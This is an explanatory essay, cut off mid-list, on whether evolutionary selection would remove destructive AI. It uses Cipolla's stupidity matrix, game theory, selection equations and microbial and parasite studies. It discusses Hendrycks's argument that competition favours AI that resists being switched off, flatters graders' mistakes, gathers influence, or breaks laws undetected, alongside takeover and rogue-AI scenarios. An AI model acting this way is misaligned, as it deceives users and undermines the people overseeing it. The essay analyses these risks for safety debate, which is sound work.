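# Would evolution penalise destructive behaviour in advanced AI, and are optimal agents evil?

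## Three claims about destructive AI, and the terms they depend on

Companies and governments build many AI systems, copy and adapt the ones that work, and abandon the rest. Several writers have compared this process to evolution, and they disagree about where it leads. One hopeful argument is roughly that destructive AI would not last, because destroying things is stupid and evolution selects against stupidity. The machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos published a version of this argument in 2015. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, quote his prediction that a system which failed to do what people want "would be severely unfit and soon die out".

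The everyday argument runs together three claims that need separate evidence:

1. Selection removes destructive agents. (An agent, here, is any system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal.)
2. Intelligence reduces destructive choices, so a more capable AI would do less damage.
3. Cooperation beats conflict for an optimal agent, meaning one that always acts in the way that serves its goal best.

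An opposing, bleaker view is that the optimal agent is evil. Some people attribute it to Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. The underlying worry is older than the slogan. *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation, even raised the possibility of banning agents that use extensive computation to plan over the long term in environments that include people.

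Pessimists rely on two arguments, which Boudry's Quillette essay *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) distinguishes. The first is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, you can't fetch coffee if you're dead. Boudry thinks this argument rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and wanting are related. The second is Darwinian selection, which he considers a proven source of selfish and aggressive creatures in any medium, including silicon. Whether or not he is right about instrumental convergence, evidence for one argument is not evidence for the other.

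### Wasteful harm and profitable harm

"Stupid" is doing a lot of work in the hopeful argument. A mock-scientific essay by the economist Carlo Cipolla helps to pin it down. Cipolla, in *The Basic Laws of Human Stupidity*, sorts acts by who gains and who loses:

| | Others gain | Others lose |
|---|---|---|
| **The actor gains** | Intelligent | Bandit |
| **The actor loses** | Helpless | Stupid |

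Cipolla calls an act stupid if it harms others and the actor gains nothing or even loses by it. This report calls such harm wasteful harm. For example, a company might tell an AI agent to fix the bugs in an operating system, and the agent might erase the users' files without fixing the bugs. Everyone would be worse off, and the agent would have failed at its task.

An actor who profits by harming others is a bandit. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) gives a hypothetical AI example in which one company instructs its agents never to break the law, while a less scrupulous rival tells its agents not to get caught breaking it. The rival's agents may commit crimes only rarely, but they have more options and come out ahead whenever a crime would be profitable and go unnoticed.

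It's easy to see why competition would weed out the file-eraser, but much harder to see why it would weed out the undetected criminal. Calling both destructive hides this difference. Cipolla says the bandit has a "nasty rationality", which at least lets victims predict the attack and build defences.

The amount of damage doesn't determine which kind of harm an act is, either. Cipolla's "perfect" bandit steals £100 and costs the victim exactly £100. Most bandits, he thinks, destroy more than they take, and his example is someone who kills a person to rob him of £50. Cipolla places this murderer close to the border of stupidity, but the murderer still gains £50. An AI could likewise do enormous damage for a small gain, and its competitors or owners might measure only the gain.

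Cipolla defines mutually beneficial acts as "intelligent" and explains the bandit as someone not bright enough to find a plan that profits both sides. That explanation is a version of the second claim, and he gives no evidence for it. The standard denial of a link between intelligence and benefiting others is the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

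Some destructive acts also harm whoever commits them. Cipolla calls people "super-stupid" if they injure themselves along with their victims, and an AI agent would fit this category if it seized so much computing power that it crashed the machines it was running on. Often, though, the gain comes first and the harm later. *The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) treats the growth of a tumour as natural selection among cells. Some cells escape the normal controls, divide very fast and crowd out their neighbours. They keep multiplying until the patient dies, and then they die too. The same act can therefore look beneficial over a short period and fatal over a longer one. It can also look successful when measured in copies and wasteful when measured in money. Anyone who claims that destruction is disadvantageous has to specify the time period and the measure they are using.

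### Natural selection and fitness

"Punishes" is a figure of speech, since natural selection has no aims. It is a change in a population that follows when three conditions hold, which Lewontin stated in general form:

- Individuals in the population differ in their form, physiology or behaviour.
- Individuals that differ in these ways survive and reproduce at different rates.
- Fitness is heritable: parents who contribute a lot to later generations tend to have offspring who do the same.

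Genes aren't on the list. Lewontin points out that cultural inheritance would work as well as genes, and that the conditions don't require a struggle over scarce resources. If two strains of bacteria have more broth than they can eat, the strain that divides faster will make up a growing share of the population, although neither has done anything to the other. Selection can therefore operate without harm.

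The second condition should be stricter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* explains that the difference between variants has to cause the difference in their rates of reproduction. If one AI model spreads because its maker happened to sign a large customer, the model's behaviour has not been favoured, and biologists would call the change drift.

Hendrycks argues that AI systems can meet all three conditions. They can differ in their goals, their models of the world and their planning ability. New versions resemble old ones because developers modify earlier systems, reuse their data and designs, or imitate competitors' systems. Users and companies adopt some systems more widely than others.

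Fitness is the expected number of copies or descendants that a variant leaves, relative to its rivals. A variant has a fitness only in a particular environment. Lewontin describes an experiment by Sol Spiegelman's group in which strands of RNA copied themselves in a test tube and a mutant arose that resisted a chemical inhibitor. With the inhibitor present, the mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original strain every 4.1. At those rates, an hour of unchecked copying would multiply the ratio of mutant to original by about forty thousand. Without the inhibitor, both doubled every minute, so the mutation gave no advantage. The question "Does evolution penalise destructive behaviour?" is incomplete in the same way as "Is this mutation fit?", because neither specifies an environment.

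For AI, the most important feature of the environment is who, if anyone, chooses which variants to copy. Selection is domestication when people choose, as dog breeders do, and blind when nobody does. Lewontin's conditions cover both. Boudry and Friederich note that Domingos's prediction describes domestication. The prediction depends on the assumption that people are watching and deleting what they dislike.

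### What makes a policy optimal

The third claim is about the best course of action for a single agent, and here reinforcement learning supplies an exact definition. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state the agent might find itself in. The textbook page *Value of an Optimal Policy* builds the definition from two quantities. V\*(s) is the value an agent can expect if it starts in state s and follows an optimal policy. Q\*(s,a) is the value it can expect if it first takes action a and then follows that policy:

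Q\*(s,a) = Σ P(s′|s,a) × (R(s,a,s′) + γV\*(s′)), summed over every possible next state s′

P(s′|s,a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′, R is the immediate reward, and γ is a number, usually below 1, that shrinks the weight of later rewards. In every state, an optimal policy picks an action with the highest Q\*.

Other people's losses can enter this formula in two ways. R may include them, if whoever wrote the reward penalised injuries. Or the injured may retaliate or switch the agent off, so that the harm changes P and therefore the rewards the agent can expect later. If neither happens, harm doesn't reduce the agent's expected reward, and the optimal policy includes as much of it as is useful. The claim that the optimal agent is evil is therefore incomplete until we specify a reward and a world, just as a claim about fitness is incomplete without an environment.

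### The one-shot prisoner's dilemma

The simplest world in which the third claim runs into trouble has two agents and one meeting. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, working at the Rand Corporation, tried a game of this kind on colleagues in 1950. Imagine two AI agents that share a computing cluster. Each can cooperate by keeping to its allotment or defect by grabbing more. The payoffs below are those in the New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's dilemma*, with agent A's first in each pair:

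| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is better for A whatever B does, and the same reasoning holds for B, so both defect and get 1 when they could have had 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) shows that this result depends only on the order of the payoffs, from highest to lowest: the temptation to defect alone (5), the reward for mutual cooperation (3), the punishment for mutual defection (1) and the sucker's payoff (0). A situation where each party gains by defecting, but all do worse if all defect than if all cooperate, is a social dilemma.

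Two of Cipolla's bandits can jointly produce the result he would expect from two fools, without either making a mistake. If A defects from mutual cooperation, A gains 2 points and B loses 3, which is banditry of the type that destroys more than it takes. If B then defects as well, B gains 1 and A loses 4. Each defection benefits the agent who makes it, but together they leave both agents 2 points worse off than mutual cooperation did.

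In this game, "cooperation beats conflict" is true if it means that the pair does better by cooperating, but false if it means that an individual agent does. Repeated meetings can make the second claim true. More intelligence alone does not, because both agents can understand the game perfectly and still defect.

### Two kinds of selfishness

Biologists and ordinary speakers mean different things by "selfish", and arguments about AI switch between the two meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* explains that in biology, whether an act is altruistic depends on its effect on fitness, not on the intention behind it. A sterile worker ant leaves no offspring and spends its life helping the queen reproduce, so it is extremely altruistic in this sense, even though it presumably has no thoughts.

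Evolutionary selfishness is behaviour that raises the actor's fitness at others' expense, whatever its motive. Functional selfishness is behaviour motivated by self-interest, with no intrinsic concern for anyone else. Behaviour can be selfish in one sense and altruistic in the other. A loving parent cares about the child for the child's own sake, so the care is functionally altruistic. It is also evolutionarily selfish, because it leaves more of the parent's descendants in the next generation and reduces rival lineages' share. A babysitter who works long hours purely for the money is functionally selfish, but the work is evolutionarily altruistic if it helps a stranger's child to survive and leaves the sitter with fewer children.

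The example of the parent is more relevant to AI than that of the babysitter. The Encyclopedia's entry points out that parents who really care about their children may well leave more descendants than parents who only pretend to, so selection can favour sincere concern. Even if we found that selection favours evolutionarily selfish AI, we would still not know what such an AI cared about, if anything. Hendrycks explicitly uses "selfish" in the evolutionary sense. In that sense, an AI that automates a job and leaves someone unemployed will often count as selfish even if it has no idea what a human being is.

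### What "evil" can mean

The slogan that optimal agents are evil has at least three readings. "Evil" can mean malice, where the agent wants others to suffer. It can mean indifference, where the agent gives others' welfare no weight. It can also mean causing serious harm, whatever the motive.

The general claim that optimal agents are evil is least plausible if "evil" means malicious. Hurting people for its own sake uses time and resources, so a policy that includes it will be optimal only if the reward counts the suffering as a gain. Indifference arises much more easily, because a designer only has to leave other people out of the reward. An indifferent agent won't necessarily do serious harm, since it will leave people alone when harming them is useless or takes too much time or too many resources. An agent that cares deeply about people can also hurt them by mistake.

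Hendrycks's argument does not depend on malice. His biological example is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that hijacks an ant and drives it up a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat it. The fluke bears the ant no ill will but still harms it. For AI safety, the third reading is usually the one that matters.

### How the claims come apart

None of the three claims implies either of the others, and a few imaginary set-ups are enough to show it.

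Suppose agents earn reward only until a task ends. Exploiting other people earns them more, and more intelligent agents find more ways to do it. After each task, the operators delete every agent that did harm and copy the rest. Selection then removes the destructive agents, even though intelligence makes agents more destructive and exploitation is the optimal policy under their own reward.

Without the inspectors, the operators would simply copy whichever agents earned most. If most of the damage used to come from blunders that more intelligent agents avoid, greater intelligence would reduce destructive choices overall. But the remaining harm would be profitable, so the optimal policy would include it and the operators would keep copying the agents that cause it.

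To isolate the third claim, suppose the agents deal with the same partners for years, and the partners eventually retaliate against cheats. An optimal agent would cooperate. But each week the operators choose which agents to copy based on that week's earnings, before any partners retaliate, so cheats spread. Greater intelligence also leads to more cheating, at least at first, because an agent of middling ability can work out how to cheat without foreseeing how its partners will respond.

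Two of the claims can be true while the other is false. Boudry and Friederich discuss armed forces that select AI systems for lethality, which counts as domestication because people control the copying. Even if more intelligent systems did less damage on average and cooperation served an ideal agent best, an army that kept copying its deadliest designs would still end up with deadly ones.

Likewise, if the optimal agent is evil, the third claim is in doubt, but the first may still be true. Earlier writers imagined a powerful AI whose only goal was to make paperclips and concluded that it would try to take over the world. Hendrycks replies that such an AI would not be very fit when competing with rivals that lack its obsession. Both can be right, because turning everything into paperclips may be the optimal policy for an agent that values only paperclips, even though a rival can use the same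 resources to make more of itself.

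## When natural selection removes destructive behaviour and when it spreads it

Selection does remove one kind of destructive behaviour, and a short calculation shows how quickly. Suppose that a fraction p of a population carries a trait that makes its bearers break things to no purpose, and that the breakage costs each bearer a fraction s of its fitness. For every copy that an ordinary individual leaves, a bearer leaves only 1 − s. The bearers' share of the next generation is then:

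p′ = p(1 − s) / (1 − sp)

The numerator is the bearers' copies, p(1 − s). The denominator also includes the copies from the rest of the population, 1 − p, for a total of 1 − sp.

If half the population carries the trait (p = 0.5) and the trait reduces fitness by 10% (s = 0.1), the bearers' share falls to 47% after one generation, 26% after ten and about 0.5% after fifty. The ratio of bearers to non-bearers shrinks by a tenth every generation, and 0.9^50 is about 0.005. The share of an AI agent that erases its users' files and fixes no bugs would decline in the same way, as long as its failures lead people to copy it less.

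How quickly the trait declines depends heavily on s. If s is 1% instead of 10%, 38% of the population would still carry the trait after fifty generations, and its share would take more than five hundred generations to fall to 0.5%. In a small population, drift could easily outweigh such a small disadvantage. Still, the hopeful argument works for wasteful harm that reduces the number of copies the actor leaves.

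### When everyone shares the damage

Now suppose that the trait gives its bearers a 10% advantage over non-bearers, but damages something the whole population depends on, such as its water. The damage reduces everybody's fitness in proportion to p, the fraction of the population that carries the trait, with a reduction of half when everybody carries it. A non-bearer therefore leaves 1 − 0.5p copies, and a bearer leaves 1.1 times as many.

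Because the damage multiplies both numbers by the same factor, it cancels out when we work out the bearers' share of the next generation:

p′ = 1.1p / (1 + 0.1p)

This is the earlier equation with s = −0.1. The shared damage has dropped out of it altogether, and would have done so however large it was. If the trait starts in 1% of the population, the result is as follows, with average fitness measured against an undamaged population that lacks the trait:

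| Generation | Share with the trait | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1.00 |
| 25 | 10% | 0.96 |
| 50 | 54% | 0.77 |
| 75 | 93% | 0.59 |
| 100 | 99% | 0.55 |

At every step an individual does better with the trait than without it, since the alternative is to suffer the same damage and forgo the gain. This is a social dilemma with a whole population in place of two players. (Nobody in it retaliates; dealings that repeat between the same parties can change the outcome.)

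Whether the population survives depends on how far its reproduction exceeded replacement level before the trait spread. If an individual in undamaged surroundings leaves two surviving offspring, a population in which everyone has the trait leaves 1.1 each and can survive. If that individual leaves only 1.5, the figure falls to about 0.8 and the population dies out. The trait spreads at the same rate in both cases.

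Biologists call such a situation a tragedy of the commons, after Garrett Hardin's example of herders who share a pasture. If an extra cow earns its owner £100 but costs the village £300 in lost grazing, and thirty herders share that loss equally, the owner bears £10 of it and gains £90 overall. *The Tragedy of the Commons in Evolutionary Biology* (Rankin, Bargum and Kokko, 2007) reviews how far the analogy holds for organisms that can't negotiate or pass laws. It calls a tragedy "collapsing" if the resource vanishes and "component" if competition wastes only part of it.

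Trees are an example of a component tragedy. A taller tree gets more light and shades its neighbours, so selection favours height, but the total amount of light stays the same and every tree has to put resources into a trunk. Tall stands are less productive than short ones would be, yet forests persist. In the Cape honey bee, by contrast, workers that stop helping and lay their own eggs can cause the whole colony to collapse. Rankin and colleagues expect component tragedies to be very common, because selection between individuals is usually stronger than selection between groups. They leave open how often groups collapse.

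### Populations that destroyed themselves

The best-known experiments on collapse use *Myxococcus xanthus*, a bacterium whose starving cells gather and build a fruiting body that releases spores. Some cells form the parts that don't become spores. A cheater strain contributes less to those parts and turns more of its own cells into spores.

Cheaters can gain a large advantage. In one test in *Mutation of rpoB Shifts the Nutrient Threshold Triggering Myxococcus Multicellular Development* (2022), a cheater strain made up 1% of the cells at the start and about 25% of the spores at the end, so each cheater cell left roughly 33 times as many spores as each normal cell. The same strain develops poorly when grown by itself, so its success depends on the neighbours it displaces.

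In a 2003 study, Francesca Fiegna and Gregory Velicer mixed cheaters with normal bacteria and took the mixtures through repeated cycles of starvation and regrowth. Some cheaters persisted. Rankin and colleagues recount that others invaded, destroyed the fruiting structures the spores depended on, and drove the population extinct.

A population crash that leaves survivors can end differently. *Divergence of functional effects among bacterial sRNA paralogs* recounts the history of a *Myxococcus* strain that had picked up 14 mutations while living in rich liquid food, where it had no need to form spores. The strain could exploit its ancestor but could no longer develop properly without it. These cheaters caused a population crash, but some cells survived, so selection could still favour a descendant with one further mutation. That mutation restored both the fruiting bodies and high spore production,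 and researchers named the new strain "phoenix".

Cheating has also caused populations of other bacteria to collapse. *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* can live on milk protein if it secretes enzymes that digest the protein outside the cell, where any neighbour can use the result. *Identification of PilD mutants reveals the iterative social evolution in Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (2025) describes three experiments in which 10% of the starting cells could not make the enzymes. These mutants barely grew on their own, but their share of the mixed population rose rapidly, and the population collapsed in all three experiments.

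A population can also destroy itself without a separate class of cheaters. Ratzke, Denk and Gore (2018), in *Ecological suicide in microbes*, grew a soil bacterium of the genus *Paenibacillus* on glucose. As the bacteria multiplied, they secreted acids that lowered the medium's pH from neutral to about 4, a level that kills them. Within 24 hours the researchers could find no living cells. Adding enough buffer, a substance that resists changes in acidity, kept the bacteria alive, which confirmed that the acid was killing them.

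Anything that slowed the bacteria's growth could also save them. Cultures that died when given a lot of sugar survived when given only a little. Moderate doses of an antibiotic, alcohol or salt rescued cultures that would otherwise have wiped themselves out. With an intermediate amount of buffer, dense cultures died and sparse ones lived, so populations moved daily into fresh medium alternated between rapid growth and collapse.

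Ratzke and colleagues then screened 119 soil strains and tested 21 of those that changed the acidity of their surroundings most. Five killed themselves off at low buffer but grew at high buffer. Because the tested strains were chosen for being likely to do this, the result doesn't show how common the behaviour is among microbes in general.

The experiment also doesn't prove that selection produced the behaviour. The researchers suspect that a cell that burns glucose quickly outgrows a slower neighbour even while it helps to poison them both, as in the calculation above. But they present this as speculation, and they never grew fast-burning and slow-burning cells in competition. They also cite contrary evidence from some *Burkholderia* bacteria, which use chemical signals to switch their metabolism before their surroundings become deadly. Mutants without the signals kill themselves off.

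When selection leads a population to extinction in this way, biologists call it evolutionary suicide. *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems* (2019) notes that it occurs in a wide range of ecological models but that empirical researchers have given it little attention. The shortage of field examples is weak evidence that it is rare because, as Rankin and colleagues point out, a collapse tends to destroy the population a biologist would need to study.

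### Selecting hens by the cage

Many shared resources survive, so something must often limit the damage. Sometimes an individual stops gaining from taking more. An animal with an ever larger territory, for example, eventually can't travel fast enough to use it all. Sometimes other individuals penalise cheating. In many insect colonies, workers eat the eggs that other workers lay. And sometimes the victims are relatives that share many of the actor's genes, so harming them reduces the number of copies of those genes.

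Under Hamilton's rule, a gene for a helpful or restrained act can spread if rb > c, where c is the fitness the actor loses, b is the fitness others gain and r is how closely they are related to the actor. For half-siblings r is a quarter, so if an act of restraint loses the actor 1 unit of fitness, it has to save its half-siblings more than 4 units for the gene to spread.

Chicken breeders have tested what happens when selection acts on whole families. Breeding from the individual hens that lay the most, the obvious way to get more eggs, can reduce the total when hens share a cage. According to *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* (2023), the top layers in a shared cage are also the most aggressive birds, pecking out their cage-mates' feathers and even cannibalising them. A farmer who breeds from them unintentionally rewards harm that benefits the hens causing it.

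Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, changed the unit of selection by housing each father's daughters together and keeping or rejecting the family as a group. Between the second generation and the sixth, annual mortality fell from 68% to 8.8%, about the same as the 9.1% among unselected hens living alone. Over the same generations, eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237. Most of the improvement in survival had come by the third generation.

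Since the unselected hens lived alone, that comparison can't separate the effect of selection from other differences between the years. *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* (Muir, Bijma and Schinckel, 2013) describes a more convincing, direct test from earlier work, in which breeders started from one base population and selected either individuals or groups. Group selection greatly improved survival in shared cages, while individual selection reduced it and produced birds that pecked one another's feathers and died of cannibalism.

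In the 2013 quail experiment, researchers selected all the birds for weight in the same way, but housed some with their kin and others with unrelated birds. Mortality was 6.6% in the kin groups and 8.5% in the mixed ones, and weight rose ten times as fast per generation in the kin groups.

The peaceful hens support the hopeful argument only up to a point, because a person chose which cages to breed from, making the experiment an example of domestication. Group selection doesn't inherently favour peace either. It produces whatever group traits the selector or the environment favours. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects* (2014) describes flour-beetle experiments in which selecting whole groups was equally effective at producing larger populations and smaller ones.

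Without a breeder, selection between groups is strong only in special circumstances. Muir and colleagues list small groups, close relatives within them, few migrants, and groups that fail completely, so that no survivor breeds elsewhere. They report that most biologists think this combination is too rare to explain much cooperation in nature, although the dispute continues. Migrants must be few because they can carry a destructive gene out of a failing group. Muir and colleagues also discuss "Trojan genes", which help their bearers reproduce but make the offspring less likely to survive. Such a gene can spread through a population while pushing it towards extinction, and groups that lack the gene can prevent this only if no migrant brings it in.

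Some natural arrangements nearly meet the requirements. *Bottleneck size drives the evolution of cooperative traits in an aggregative multicellular myxobacterium* (2026) reports that *Myxococcus* populations came to consist of robust cooperators after tight bottlenecks, in which few cells founded the next population. Exploiters persisted when the bottlenecks were looser. Rankin, López-Sepulcre and colleagues argue in *Species-level selection reduces selfishness through competitive exclusion* that species weakened by internal conflict lose out to competing species. In both cases the restraint comes from having many groups, some of which fail and are replaced by others.

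### How deadly a parasite becomes

The closest biological parallel to the claim that destroying what you depend on is stupid comes from parasites. *Theory and Empiricism in Virulence Evolution* (2014) explains that early theorists expected parasites to evolve to be harmless, because damaging the host seemed a poor long-term strategy. In the mid-20th century, biologists began to ask which of several competing strains would spread fastest, and found that it was not always the least harmful one.

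The usual measure of a strain's success is R₀, the number of new infections that one infected host causes when everyone else is susceptible. In its simplest form:

R₀ = β(α) / (μ + α + γ)

Here α is the parasite's virulence, meaning the rate at which the infection kills hosts. The rate at which hosts die of other causes is μ, and γ is the rate at which they recover. Dividing 1 by the sum of these three rates gives the average length of an infection. The transmission rate, β, is the number of new infections per day, and writing it as β(α) shows that it depends on virulence. (A fuller version, in Cressler, McLeod and colleagues (2015), *The adaptive evolution of virulence*, also multiplies by the density of uninfected hosts, which we can hold fixed for now.)

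A parasite that multiplies faster inside its host is more likely to infect others, which raises the transmission rate β, but it is also more likely to kill the host and cut the infection short. If β levels off as virulence rises, parasites with intermediate virulence spread best. If β keeps rising in proportion to virulence, selection keeps favouring more virulent parasites.

An invented example shows the difference. Let μ and γ add up to 0.1 per day. In the levelling-off case, let β = α / (α + 0.1), and in the proportional case let β = 5α:

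| Virulence α, per day | Average infection | Infected hosts killed by it | R₀ if transmission levels off | R₀ if transmission is proportional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 8 days | 20% | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 5 days | 50% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.4 | 2 days | 80% | 1.6 | 4.0 |

If transmission levels off as virulence rises, the strain with a virulence of 0.1 beats both the milder strain and the deadlier one, though it still kills half of the hosts it infects. If transmission is proportional to virulence, the deadliest strain wins, and a still deadlier one would beat it. *The three Ts of virulence evolution during zoonotic emergence* (2021) states the general result that a linear trade-off favours maximum virulence and a saturating one favours an intermediate level. *The virulence–transmission relationship in an obligate killer* (2017) notes that an accelerating trade-off also favours the maximum,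 and that few studies have tested which shape real parasites follow.

The first evidence for the trade-off came from field and laboratory studies of myxoma virus in rabbits, according to *Virus shedding kinetics and unconventional virulence tradeoffs* (2021). In the original account, rabbits took longer to recover from the more virulent strains, which partly made up for the infections that death cut short. Reviewers disagree about how much evidence has followed. *The three Ts* cites support from several host–parasite pairs, whereas Cressler and colleagues found direct demonstrations surprisingly uncommon and noted that few experiments measured the rates used in the theory.

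The theory is better at predicting what happens when a parasite's dependence on its host changes. A parasite that passes from parent to offspring depends on its host surviving and reproducing. Cressler and colleagues report that in several experiments, increasing this kind of transmission reduced virulence, while increasing transmission between unrelated hosts raised it. Parasites that can survive outside a host should lose less by killing one. Among 16 parasites of the human respiratory tract, those that last longest in the environment, such as smallpox virus, tend to be the deadliest. However, a comparison of 16 viruses that infect *E. coli* found the opposite pattern.

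### Do parasites wipe out their hosts?

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry expects that even if some AI systems began to reproduce without human control, the result would be an arms race between attack and defence that neither side wins permanently. He writes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction and predators rarely kill all their prey. He adds that defenders have fought computer viruses for decades and catch up with each new one long before it has infected every machine.

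Extinction counts support him on how often this happens. McCallum, Foufopoulos and Grogan (2024), in *Infectious disease as a driver of declines and extinctions*, cite a survey that attributed only 31 of 833 animal and plant extinctions to infectious disease, just under 4%. They believe such figures are too low, because pathogens are easy to miss and extinct species leave little to test. On Christmas Island, two native rodents disappeared within about a decade of the arrival of black rats in 1899. Researchers could link the loss to a parasite only because museums held specimens from before and after the rats arrived, and only the later ones contained the parasite's DNA.

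One mechanism behind the pattern is that transmission slows as hosts die off, if infection depends on how often hosts meet. For the strain in the table with an R₀ of 2.5, once the host population falls below 40% of its original density, each infection causes fewer than one new infection on average, and the parasite dies out while hosts remain. This can happen even if selection has not made the parasite less harmful.

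The exceptions occur when a pathogen can keep spreading as its host declines. The chytrid fungus, which causes a fatal skin disease in amphibians, has wiped out more than 70 species and endangered about 500. It also lives on amphibians that tolerate it, so it keeps producing infectious spores while a vulnerable species dies out. A pathogen can also keep spreading if it survives in soil or water, or if its spread depends on the proportion of hosts infected instead of host density, as is typical of sexually transmitted diseases. McCallum and colleagues add that hosts that have not evolved with a pathogen may suffer especially badly. White-nose syndrome has eliminated bats from parts of North America since 2006, though the fungus that causes it seems to have coexisted with European bats for millennia.

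A parasite seldom exterminates a host that it can't survive without. The comparison is therefore reassuring about an AI system only as long as the system needs people to run its machines and supply its power.

Boudry notes an exception to his claim about predators. Human hunters drove several species of large animal to extinction in the late Pleistocene. He describes this as a contest between one uniquely intelligent, technologically skilled species and some large, dumb animals, and replies that out-of-control AIs would face benign, domesticated AIs as well as people. His reply is reasonable if the defenders are roughly as capable as the attackers and have time to respond. But the exception shows that much more capable hunters can wipe out prey such as the mammoth and still leave descendants.

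His answer to the possibility of a much faster attacker is less convincing. He accepts that a rogue AI could pose an existential risk if it improved itself so quickly that it won before anyone could react, but he calls this very implausible in light of other kinds of evolution. Yet parasites, prey and computer viruses are in stalemates because their opponents survived long enough to adapt. We can't infer from those cases how likely it is that an AI would leave its opponents no time to adapt.

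### What the hopeful argument needs

Natural selection will reliably remove a destructive trait if five conditions hold:

- Many competitors exist, and some of them lack the trait.
- The competition runs for enough rounds to let small differences add up.
- New copies inherit the trait, or its absence, from the old ones.
- The cost falls on the actor and makes it less fit than its rivals. A cost that everyone bears equally cancels out.
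- The damage leaves survivors, including some that behave better and can take over.

Much of the debate about AI companies concerns the first four conditions. Hendrycks thinks competition between companies favours selfish systems, while Boudry and Friederich reply that people still do the selecting. The conditions fail much more completely in two situations that people worried about catastrophe have in mind.

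Suppose a single destructive AI system has become dominant and has no rivals left. In the selection equation, p is then 1, so p′ = (1 − s) / (1 − s) = 1. The destructive trait stays at 100% for any value of s below 1, because there are no rivals to leave more copies. The system might still fail through its own mistakes, as the acid-producing bacteria did, but no better-behaved competitor would take its place. If it ran as many copies that differed from one another, selection could start again among them. It would then favour the copies best at getting copied, which need not be the ones that treat people well.

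The other situation is an irreversible catastrophe, where even a large number of competitors doesn't help. Suppose a trait gives its bearers 10% more copies per generation, but as long as anyone carries it, there is a 1% chance per generation of an accident that kills the entire population. The accident kills bearers and non-bearers alike, so it doesn't change the trait's relative fitness. If the population survives 100 generations, the trait will have spread from 1% to 99% of it, as in the earlier table. The chance of surviving that long is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

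Selection never acts against the risk during those 100 generations, because the trait brings only gains until the accident, which leaves no one to select. If there were thousands of separate populations, the cautious ones could outlast the others and spread into the empty places, much as Muir refilled his cages from the families that survived. Humanity has no spare populations, so whatever prevents an accident on that scale has to work before the first one happens.

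## Does competition among AI systems favour selfish ones?

The best-known argument that competition will favour selfish AI comes from Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and rests on two premises. The first is that natural selection may come to dominate AI development, because competition weakens the safety measures that would otherwise decide which systems survive. The second is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both premises hold, the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish in the evolutionary sense, meaning that they will spread at people's expense, whatever their motives. Responsible developers can't prevent this just by building altruistic systems, because other developers will build less altruistic ones that outcompete theirs.

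### How selection could produce selfish AI

Hendrycks expects AI development to meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. He expects many different AI systems, because armies, companies and private users want different things, and because a varied group often makes better decisions than any one of its members. He doubts that a single AI will suddenly overtake all the others. He also expects companies to copy whatever succeeds, as TikTok's competitors did with addictive short clips.

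The strength of selection depends on how fierce the competition is and how many generations pass. Hendrycks expects companies to check an AI's work carefully at first and then drop the checks after months without trouble, because checking slows them down and their rivals won't wait. Generations could also be very short if AI systems redesign one another, with perhaps thousands of modifications in an hour.

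His historical evidence starts with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 by following rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero later taught itself to play from the basic rules of the game, and large language models gained abilities their developers had not foreseen. At each step, developers gave up some transparency for better performance. This history supports the first premise, since it shows competition overriding a property that helps keep AI safe. It gives little support to the second, because a program can be opaque without being selfish.

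For the second premise, Hendrycks lists traits that could help an AI spread. One is being useful, though seeming useful also works. People who grade an AI's answers reward what they believe to be true, so they also reward agreement with their own mistakes. Another is being hard to switch off. A company that needs to cut costs will delete an assistant nobody relies on before it deletes the one that runs the payroll. A third is gaining influence and resources, which lets an AI do more for its owner and gives the owner more reason to keep it. An AI can have these traits without ill will and without knowing that it is competing.

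### Why altruism might not extend to people

Vampire bats have evolved to regurgitate blood for hungry members of their group. Hendrycks concludes that most of the mechanisms behind such generosity would not protect people from AI, because they would lead AI systems to help one another instead.

Reciprocity works when each side expects something in return. People have plenty to offer an AI that depends on them for electricity and repairs. But Hendrycks expects that once AI systems are far more capable than any human, they will gain little from cooperating with us, just as people cooperate with one another but rarely with ravens.

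Kinship is even less promising as a reason for AIs to help people. Under Hamilton's rule, a tendency to help others can spread when rb > c, where r is the relatedness between helper and recipient, b is the benefit to the recipient and c is the cost to the helper. Between an AI and a person, r is roughly zero, so no benefit to the person can make up for a cost to the AI. (Hendrycks reverses the inequality, but his conclusion still holds.) Two exact copies of a model have an r of 1, so a tendency to help the other copy can spread whenever b > c. Hendrycks adds that we are more closely related to cows than to AIs, and we wouldn't want AIs to treat us the way we treat cows.

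Group selection has a similar drawback. Chimpanzees are often generous within their own troop and vicious towards other troops. A mixed group of people and AIs would beat a group of only AIs if the people added something, which becomes less likely as the AIs improve.

Some people hope that a more intelligent AI would work out what is right and act on it. Hendrycks replies that this hope depends on three further premises:

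1. Moral claims can be true or false, and reasoning can discover which are true.
2. The true ones are good for humans if AIs apply them.
3. An AI that knows them will act on them.

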